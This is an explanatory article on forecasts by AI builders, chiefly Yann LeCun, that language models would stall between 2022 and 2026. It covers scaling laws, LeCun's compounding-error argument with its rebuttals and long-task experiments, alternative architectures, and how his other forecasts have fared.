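# Forecasts by AI builders that language models would stall, 2022–2026

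## What would it mean for language models to stall?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the agents that now write much of the world's software. Between 2022 and 2026, several people who build these models publicly forecast that they would stop improving, or that the main method of improving them would stop working. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that errors accumulate when a model writes text one piece at a time. Others expected developers to run out of human-written text, or expected the first and largest stage of training to stop being worth its cost. Whether any of them was right depends a good deal on what "stall" means, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how the models work.

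### How a language model writes and learns

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word on average. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and ∏ means "multiply over all positions". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, the sentence's probability is that of "I", times that of "really" after "I", times that of "like" after "I really", times that of "chocolate" after "I really like". The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds exactly for any text. Errors can only come from poor estimates of the factors or from the way a model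 generates text. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text, including any mistakes. A model that works in this loop is called autoregressive, and LeCun's argument about errors starts from the loop.

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the true next token gets a higher probability. Training at this scale is possible because nobody has to label the text. In pretraining the model always continues from the true text, whereas in later use it must continue from its own output (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

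Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including training on example dialogues and adjustment towards the answers people prefer. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. According to Raschka, post-training gives the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining.

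### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining has its own measure, called the loss or log-perplexity. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true token, averaged over a text the model has not seen. A lower loss is better.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693 and 1.386, and the loss is their average, 1.040. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.83, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. In base two, the negative logarithms are 1 bit and 2 bits, the space an ideal code would need to store each token using the model's predictions. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) can describe pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's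 chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure of progress between companies.

Loss has limits as a measure for judging these forecasts. Scores depend on the test text and on how a developer cuts text into tokens, so comparisons between companies are unreliable, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) warns. Loss also describes only the raw pretrained model and leaves out post-training, such as reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, which on its own would have suggested a stall, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

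### Why bigger training runs need more text

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model, the amount of text and the computation spent. The one behind much of the worry about text comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

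where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable whoever is guessing. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

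With those constants, the formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The size penalty is 0.05 and the text penalty is 0.25, so nearly all of the reducible loss came from the limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same computing budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at about 1.94, and in practice Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and found that the published fit described them poorly, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact constants.

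Computation links the two quantities. Running a model over one token takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). That makes six per parameter per token, so a training run costs

C ≈ 6ND

On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore gets less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a growing budget is to increase model size and text in about equal proportion, which came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the cost formula gives C = 120N², so model size and text each grow with the square root of computation, and a budget a hundred times larger requires ten times the text. Their own projections are similar, with 221 times Gopher's computation requiring 21.2 trillion tokens, about 14 times what they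 thought best for Gopher's budget. The advice in the 2020 work had been to put most new computation into size, with only 1.8 times the text for a tenfold budget. A shortage of text looked remote under that advice, but after 2022 it seemed to follow directly from growing budgets.

The figure of 20 training tokens per parameter holds up when researchers refit the original data, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports. Using other data, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12, and *Skaling* (2026) finds that it falls as the budget grows. The bigger change is that developers stopped aiming for 20. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Longer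 training also helps when a system draws many answers to each question, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 base models. Among those with 1 to 10 billion parameters that use every parameter on every token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter. For a given amount of computation, a smaller model trains on more tokens, so this practice brings a shortage of text nearer unless developers repeat their data.

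### Four claims under one name

People who speak of a stall may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

One claim, about architecture, is that a program that predicts the next token cannot do certain jobs, such as planning, however large it grows. The scaling law provides almost no evidence on this, because it predicts a model's average surprise, not which tasks the model can perform. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim, though people may then argue over whether a system with reinforcement learning and outside tools counts as the kind of program the forecaster had in mind.

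The data claim is that human-written text will run out. In the formula, D stops growing, but the loss can still fall because a larger N shrinks the size penalty. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and the 2022 constants, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of about 1.85, against Chinchilla's 1.94. Huang and colleagues fit a newer form of the law in which the larger penalty dominates, so extra size helps less when text is scarce. To conclude under either law that progress will stop, a forecaster must also assume that nothing else can replace new human text, and the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

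Another claim is that returns to pretraining will shrink. In one sense this was already widely accepted, since the scaling law itself predicts shrinking returns. Multiplying Chinchilla's computation by ten, split evenly between model size and text, lowers the predicted loss by 0.072. The next two tenfold increases lower it by 0.051 and 0.036. A forecast of smaller gains per dollar therefore adds very little unless it means that loss will fall more slowly than the law predicts, or that lower loss will stop producing more capable models.

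The last claim is that developers will replace the current recipe while progress continues. This would hardly be a stall, but the claim often appears alongside the one about returns. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that the pretraining approach "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning methods instead. Both can be true, and together they amount to a forecast of continued progress. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's published losses this way, attributing almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models. If that interpretation is right, this period supports the forecast that pretraining would stall but counts against the forecast that language models would.

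### How to score a loose forecast

A forecast that anyone can score without interpreting its wording has a date, a measurable quantity and some possible observation that would refute it. Hoffmann and colleagues quote a good example. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any model would have reached by given dates, and their average for June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla had passed that by March 2022, so the forecasters were too cautious.

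Stall forecasts seldom specify a date and a quantity. "Scaling is hitting a wall" gives neither, so a scorer has to infer both from what the speaker said elsewhere at the time. This usually leaves two plausible readings, a weak one that is easy to satisfy and a strong one that would be notable if it came true. A fair scorer evaluates both and states which one the speaker's argument needed.

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading | What would refute the strong reading |
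|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Next-token prediction is an inefficient route to some ability | No model of this kind will reach the ability | Such a model shows the ability on fresh tasks |
| Data | Unused human-written text becomes scarce | Progress stops when it does | Models keep improving after developers have used most of it |
| Returns | Each tenfold increase in computation buys less | Loss flattens, or lower loss stops helping | Loss on a fixed text keeps falling and abilities rise with it |
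| Replacement | Developers move effort to other methods | Leading systems no longer rest on a pretrained language model | Leading systems still start from one |

Whether a forecast looks right can depend on the date it is checked. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year and then 14%. On this measure, a 2024 claim that pretraining gains had slowed to a crawl would have looked right at the end of 2025 and quite wrong a year later. An undated forecast can never be refuted, because the most a scorer can say against it is that it has not come true yet.

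A forecast that assumes "current trends continue" isn't tested if those trends break. Giving a stall a small probability also doesn't count as predicting one. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI scaling would stagnate for lack of data at 10%, so he was forecasting that it probably would not.

### Who counts as a builder

A builder is a person who designs or trains AI systems, or who directs such work. The term includes LeCun, Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, but not journalists, investors or academics who only study finished models. The distinction matters because builders have had evidence that others lacked. Kaplan says companies rarely share loss curves, and OpenAI published its own only in November 2026, so for most of the period outsiders could not check builders' statements about returns to pretraining. Builders also have products to sell and rival research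 programmes to defend, so their forecasts may not be candid.

The best-known calculation about running out of text is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). In the 2024 revision, they projected that if trends held, developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. Builders often cite this forecast, but most of its authors worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and does not build language models. The forecast is more specific than most builders' forecasts, with a condition, a quantity and a range of dates, but it is narrower than many who cite it suggest. Villalobos and colleagues argued that human text could not sustain scaling beyond this decade, but that progress might continue through model-written training text, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient use of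 data.

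## Do small errors doom systems that write one token at a time?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models fits on one slide. Suppose every token a model writes has a small probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and a text that has left the set never returns. An answer of n tokens is correct only if all n tokens stay inside, so

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For any fixed e above zero, this shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

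LeCun made the argument in an opening statement at a New York University debate on 24 March 2023 (dated in Chalmers, 2023, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*). He repeated it soon afterwards in Twitter posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. LeCun wrote that training and feedback from human raters can both make e smaller, but the model still writes token by token. A real solution, in his view, would have to give up autoregression and keep the fluency.

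The formula kept appearing in talks. It is in a listener's notes on a July 2023 keynote at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI*. LeCun (2024) showed it at Harvard in *Objective-Driven AI*, under the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He told another NYU audience in September 2025 that such models were doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

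The safer citation for the formula is the slides from the March 2023 debate, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) credit in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Some writers, including Miranda (2026) in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credit an earlier position paper, LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. But that paper's section on why scaling is not enough has no such formula. LeCun's two reasons there are that predicting tokens suits text better than continuous signals such as video, and that the models of the time could not search among possible courses of action.

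LeCun's forecast that autoregressive models are "doomed" includes no date or quantity. It could mean only that, at any given error rate, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain a mistake, or it could mean that these models will never reliably produce long correct work and developers will have to replace them. His posts and slides point to the stronger reading, since the models would not be doomed if training could keep increasing the length at which mistakes become likely.

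### How fast the probability falls

Under the formula, an answer has an even chance of being correct at a length of about (ln 2)/e, or 0.693/e, tokens. This half-life is 69 tokens, about a paragraph, if the error rate is 1%, and 693 tokens, about a page, if it is 0.1%. With a 0.1% error rate and answers of 10,000 tokens, about one answer in 22,000 would be correct.

| Error rate per token | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
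|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate, e, lets answers be ten times longer with the same reliability. The formula therefore predicts a stall only if e stops falling, and it doesn't imply that this will happen.

Sinha and colleagues turn this into an argument against the stall forecasters. Keeping LeCun's assumptions for the moment, they solve for the longest task a model can finish with success rate s when it gets each step right with probability p:

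H = ln s / ln p

With s at 50%, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model can finish from 69 steps to 693, and raising it again to 99.99% lengthens the task to about 6,900. Each improvement makes the task about ten times longer. But the first adds 0.9 percentage points of step accuracy and the second only 0.09, so progress on a test made of single steps would seem to have nearly stopped.

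They also run the calculation backwards. For the length to keep doubling from a single step, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, so each doubling needs a smaller gain. Scores on short questions can therefore flatten while the length of work a model can do grows exponentially. This arithmetic shows only that the two are compatible. Whether real models behave this way depends on whether their errors resemble the ones in the formula.

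### Are errors constant, independent and permanent?

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one. Miranda accepts the algebra but considers it an open question whether the assumptions hold for systems that people actually run. LeCun has conceded some of this. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

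Whether errors are independent matters less than one might expect. Let hₜ be the chance that token t takes the text out of the correct set, given that no earlier token did. For any model, the probability of a correct answer is the product of the terms (1 − hₜ). LeCun's formula is the case where hₜ always equals e. If the risks vary, the product tends to zero only when they add up to infinity, so the argument depends on the model continuing to add risk at a steady rate as it writes.

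The formula's assumption that every token carries the same risk seems doubtful for many texts. Most tokens finish a word, close a bracket or repeat a name, and a competent model hardly ever gets those wrong. The risk is concentrated where the model makes a real decision, such as which method to use in a proof. Suppose a 10,000-token answer contains 100 such decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, and the rest is safe. The answer is then correct 90% of the time, whereas the formula with a 0.1% risk for every token gives 0.005%. Longer work usually involves more decisions, so accuracy still falls with length, but more slowly.

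In a later post, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) makes a related point using *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues. Miranda reads the paper's results as showing that performance collapses with a problem's depth, meaning how many operations build on one another, rather than with the number of tokens. LeCun's Harvard slide cites the same paper in support of the formula.

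Another reply is that many different texts can be correct. If a writer has two acceptable wordings at each of 20 places, there are about a million acceptable versions, and a model has less than one chance in 900,000 of matching any particular one. Such a mismatch isn't an error, and LeCun's definition allows for this, because he speaks of a tree of correct answers with many branches. But e is commonly estimated from how often a model departs from a reference text, which makes the estimate far too high.

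### What happens when a model can recover

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that errors are permanent. Sawtell-Rickson tested this assumption on Llama 3, one of Meta's openly released models, by starting a sentence with the false statement that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, but on other runs it carried on with Zuckerberg in charge of some other technology company. One prompt on a small model is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows that a wrong token does not have to make the following ones wrong.

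A simple model with two states shows how much even rare recovery changes. At each token the text is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it slips off with probability e. If it is off track, it gets back with probability r. Writing Pₜ for the probability of being on track after t tokens,

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)Pₜ + r(1 − Pₜ)

A text that starts on track then has

Pₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

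As the text gets longer, the last term shrinks toward zero and the probability approaches r/(e + r). If e is again 0.1% and r is 1%, a typical detour lasts 100 tokens. The chance of being on track is then 94% after 100 tokens and 91% after 1,000, and it stays there however long the text becomes. When r = 0, the second formula reduces to LeCun's.

This is a different kind of success from the one on LeCun's slide. The model in this example still makes about nine mistakes over 10,000 tokens. Those mistakes matter in a legal contract, where every sentence has to be right, but they only add some time when just the end result matters, as with a final answer or a program that has to pass its tests. Reasoning models write out long working so that a reader can ignore it and take the answer.

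Some mistakes are permanent, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file. If one slip in every hundred is beyond repair, the probability of success again falls towards zero, but with a half-life of roughly 76,000 tokens instead of 693. LeCun's curve applies again, except that e now stands for the rate of errors that nobody catches in time, which can be a tiny fraction of all errors. Developers can lower that fraction without changing the architecture, by training models to check their work or by giving them tests to run.

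Miranda proposes plotting success against length for a model working with a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the formal language Lean, to see whether LeCun's curve or the two-state model fits better. If the two-state model, which allows for recovery, fits better, Miranda argues that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker. The post reports no result from this test.

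### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues built a task that isolates the slow accumulation of mistakes. A model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure on a long run means the model did not keep carrying out a simple procedure correctly.

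The first tests used openly released Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 1% error rate would have taken 69. Larger models lasted clearly longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

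The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on, so accuracy fell faster than on LeCun's curve. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They explain it by saying that a model trained to continue text in the likeliest way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Bigger models were no less prone to it. Errors are therefore not independent, and for models that answer directly, the dependence lowers accuracy further.

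Sinha and colleagues then repeated the test on Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the share of planted mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, and the reasoning mode drops its earlier working from the record, so the model reasons afresh each turn. Deleting the history also helped the ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers did not fully fix the problem.

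The results conflicted most sharply with LeCun's formula when models were given many words in one turn and asked for the final sum. Without writing out their working, even the largest models could not reliably handle more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100. Under the formula, longer answers should be less likely to be correct, but here they were correct far more often because the extra tokens held intermediate results that the model could build on.

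| Model | Most additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy | Error rate per addition that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The last column applies LeCun's formula to the results of Sinha and colleagues. An addition can take several tokens of working, so the implied error rate per token is even lower. The models are from 2025, and adding numbers is much easier than most paid work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated shopping and household chores.

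*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme result. Its system solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and with 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model with a 0.1% error rate per move would have no realistic chance of finishing. Meyerson and colleagues split the work so that each call to a small OpenAI model produced one move, given the current position and a description of the strategy. For each move, they sampled answers until one was a set number of votes ahead, and they discarded answers whose length or format suggested they were unreliable.

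This is possible because voting makes errors very rare. If each answer is independently right with probability p, and the system waits until one answer leads by k votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is at most about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. With p = 99.9% and a lead of three, that is about one in a billion, and the chance of a flawless million-move run is 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer needs a lead of only four votes for the same chance of success. This holds only if the system can cut the work into small steps with a definite right answer, and the samples don't all share the same mistake. Cutting the work into steps seems essential, since Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete answers helped only a little.

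Both experiments supply the plan, which is often the hard part of a real job. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, gives them software tasks that are closer to real work. It records how long skilled people take to do them, and uses those times to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite the group's 2025 finding that this length had been doubling about every seven months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide mostly because there are too few tasks long enough to make the strongest agents fail.

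In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that LeCun's kind of curve, with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, fits METR's results fairly well. On that curve, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks about a third as long as the one-hour tasks, and for 99%, about a seventieth as long. The fit isn't exact, since METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, which is about a quarter as long rather than the predicted third. Tasks of unequal difficulty could produce that gap, as could a risk of failure that falls as an agent gets further into a task.

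Ord's result is the best evidence in LeCun's favour, because these agents' success fell roughly exponentially with task length even though they could notice and repair their mistakes. It supports the weak reading, that at any one time each model has a task length beyond which it usually fails. The doubling of that length every seven months counts against the strong reading. If success follows a half-life, the risk of failure per minute halves every seven months, falling by a factor of about eleven over two years.

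### The best case for a limit

A defender of LeCun's argument in 2026 would do well to drop the constant e and ask what keeps errors from ever reaching zero. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, takes this route. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. In symbols,

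R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where X is the input, Y the desired output, H(Y) the uncertainty about the output beforehand, and I(X; Y) the amount by which knowing the input reduces it. For a sum or a fully specified program, the input settles what counts as correct and R* is 1. For "write a poem I will like", much of what matters is missing from the request, and no model can supply it except by guessing.

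Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more information could close, such as a missing document or an unstated preference, and a part that is a matter of taste and has no fixed answer. Search tools and better instructions help only with the first part. The theorem behind the ceiling applies to every kind of model, because processing an input cannot add information about the output. A replacement for autoregressive models would have the same ceiling, so this half of the paper gives LeCun no reason to prefer another architecture.

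The other half is closer to LeCun's view. Majumdar argues that writing token by token pushes reliability below the ceiling, because after a mistake the model continues from text that differs from what it should have written. How quickly this happens depends on how the parts of the output are connected. In code, most tokens depend on their neighbours and a few distant definitions, so a mistake tends to stay local. In a poem, rhyme, tone and imagery connect every part to every other. In Majumdar's example of a 1,000-token output with a 1% error rate, reliability is multiplied by e^(−10c) for code-like text and e^(−30c) for poem-like text, where e is now the base of natural logarithms and c is a constant that depends on the task. Checking along the way slows the decline for code, because a program can test each part as it appears, but does little for a poem whose quality depends on lines not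 yet written.

One proposition in this argument is wrong as printed. It assumes that the error rate per token is *at most* some value ε and concludes that the chance of failure is *at least* 1 − e^(−εL) for an output of length L, but that conclusion needs an error rate of at least ε. Reversing the inequality fixes the mathematics, but the proposition then assumes a minimum risk at every step, which is the point in dispute. Majumdar's evidence for the contrast between code and stories comes from stretches of 32 tokens, too short to reveal much about how a mistake on page one affects page ten. The framework also counts only differences in meaning, so a paraphrase does no harm, and Majumdar thereby concedes the reply that many texts can be correct.

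A more modest version of LeCun's claim survives. Where nobody can check intermediate steps and every part of the output depends on the others, errors should accumulate faster, and a model's long outputs should be less reliable than its short ones. The benchmark scores Majumdar collected fit this claim. Among tests where scores have stopped rising, the top scores are close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing tests. The claim also fits the fact that AI systems have advanced furthest in fields such as formal proof, where a checker can reject a bad step.

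Miranda hypothesizes that the models work anyway because the large companies have lowered the error rate with more data, more computation and heavy post-training, until a model can keep going for longer than its users need. Miranda writes that in 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step, and that by 2026 long chains of actions had become routine. Under this account the formula, which Miranda calls a motivation and not a theorem, was roughly right, and LeCun was wrong about how far training could reduce e.

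### Would another architecture avoid the problem?

LeCun proposes replacing language models with a system that uses a world model to predict how its surroundings will change and searches for the sequence of actions that best meets an objective. Sawtell-Rickson points out that this system would accumulate errors too, because each imperfect prediction of the next state feeds into the prediction after it. The same formula would apply, with states in place of tokens. LeCun would presumably answer that his design makes its long-range predictions in coarse, abstract terms, so there are fewer steps in which to go wrong. A language model that writes an outline before the text has some of the same advantage.

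Energy-based models, which LeCun also favours, give a single score to a complete text, so they don't make a series of token choices that could each go wrong. But their scores are harder to turn into probabilities. An autoregressive model does this by adding up one term for each token in its vocabulary at every step, while an energy-based model has to add up one term for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of only ten tokens. Miranda describes the two kinds of model as facing the same difficulty in different forms, and suggests converting existing language models into energy-based ones, since training one from scratch would discard the work already done to lower the error rate.

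Text diffusion is the alternative that has come closest to practical use. A diffusion model starts with a passage in which every token is blank or scrambled and fills it in over several passes, working on many positions at once. Some versions can also revise tokens they have already chosen. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion parameters and found it competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. In May 2025 Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, that wrote far faster than ordinary models. It roughly matched one of the company's small models at coding but scored 40% on graduate-level science questions, against the small model's 57%. These results made diffusion a serious option for quick, cheap writing, but did not show that it makes fewer mistakes on long tasks. Filling in several tokens at once can also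 introduce errors, because the model chooses each token without taking into account its choices for the others.

Companies publish little about the design of their strongest models, so the evidence on which architectures they use in late 2026 is indirect. OpenAI publishes pretraining loss, which is a natural measure for an autoregressive model but which a diffusion model can usually only estimate. Miranda, writing in June 2026, saw no fundamental change in the architecture since 2022. The models that learned to carry out long tasks therefore very likely still write one token at a time.

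LeCun allowed for a major redesign, but in 2023 he specified that the solution would require models to stop writing autoregressively, and he said training with human feedback could not provide it. Reasoning models differ a good deal from the chatbots of early 2023, and many agents now work with tests, search tools and other models that check them. One could call that a redesign, though not the one LeCun specified. Reinforcement learning and written working have since made models better at long tasks, and both leave the token-by-token loop in place.

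## Which of Yann LeCun's other forecasts about language models have been tested?

Most of LeCun's other forecasts are easier to score than the argument about accumulating errors, because he named something language models would never do or a time by which people would abandon them. One forecast has clearly failed, and another holds only if "language model" is defined narrowly. Most of the rest have no deadline or one that hasn't arrived.

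| Claim | When LeCun made it | Falls due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | 2022 | Open to test at any time | Refuted |
| Language models are an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI | February 2023 | No date | Not yet due |
| Within about five years, nobody will build AI systems around them | 2023, again in January 2025 | 2028, then January 2030 | Not yet due |
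| Nobody will reach human-level AI within two years | January 2025 | January 2027 | Not yet due, likely to hold on LeCun's definition |
| Language models cannot reason | January 2025 | Open to test at any time | Refuted in mathematics, unless reasoning models don't count |
| Developers cannot make them factual | September 2025 | No date | Borne out if "factual" means never wrong |
| Reliable general agents will need world models | 2026 | No date | Not yet due |

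### The object on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object sitting on a table. Everybody knows that if you push the table, the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

Models trained on text alone now answer LeCun's question easily. This proves little by itself, because the interview has been online for years and is probably in the training data. But the models also answer correctly when the tester changes the scene, for example to a cat asleep on a rug that somebody drags across the room. LeCun predicted that such models would fail at any scale, so his forecast was wrong.

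The mistake was to assume that a model can learn a fact only if a text states it. Lex Fridman argued the opposite on his podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that people joke when somebody knocks a mug over, and that a reader could work out from enough of these jokes that mugs fall and break. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world is absent from text. But he had softened his claim by then. He accepted that text could teach a model that nobody travels from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, and said only that more complex cases "might be difficult".

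Text probably does lack some physical knowledge. LeCun's better example, from the same interview, is getting up from a chair, because no description in words specifies how each muscle moves.

### An off-ramp, and five years to live

On 4 February 2023, LeCun tweeted, "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp." He told TIME (*Yann LeCun*) that making the models bigger and training them on more data would not produce human intelligence. By April 2024 he was calling language models "a distraction, a dead end" (TNW, 2024).

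Calling language models insufficient for human-level AI means that they need some further component, while calling them a dead end means that a successful system will do without them. LeCun seemed to accept the milder claim in the March 2024 interview, where he agreed that a language model could handle high-level plans such as booking a flight while another kind of system dealt with physical movement. Nobody can settle which claim is right until a human-level system exists, and LeCun doesn't expect one soon. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path.

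In 2023 LeCun predicted that people would abandon language models in about five years, which would be 2028. In January 2025, at the meeting recorded in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he again gave them five years, moving the deadline to January 2030. After that, he said, "nobody in their right mind" would use them, then added that he meant as the central component of an AI system. The later forecast would therefore still hold if language models remained in use as one part among several.

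LeCun also said the timetable for a replacement depended on his own research succeeding. The evidence so far is against his forecast, since the leading systems still start from a pretrained language model. The forecast has one to three years left and could still come true, but a good deal would have to change.

### Reasoning and facts

At the same meeting, LeCun said that language models lacked four abilities that intelligence requires: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. Six months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems take many steps of argument to solve, and they are new every year, so a model can't look up the answers.

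LeCun's defence depends on what counts as a language model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose among them. LeCun calls this a primitive form of search and no longer considers such a system a pure language model. The technical distinction is real, but some reasoning models write out one long chain of working without a second network. The claim also becomes impossible to disprove if the definition excludes every language model that reasons well.

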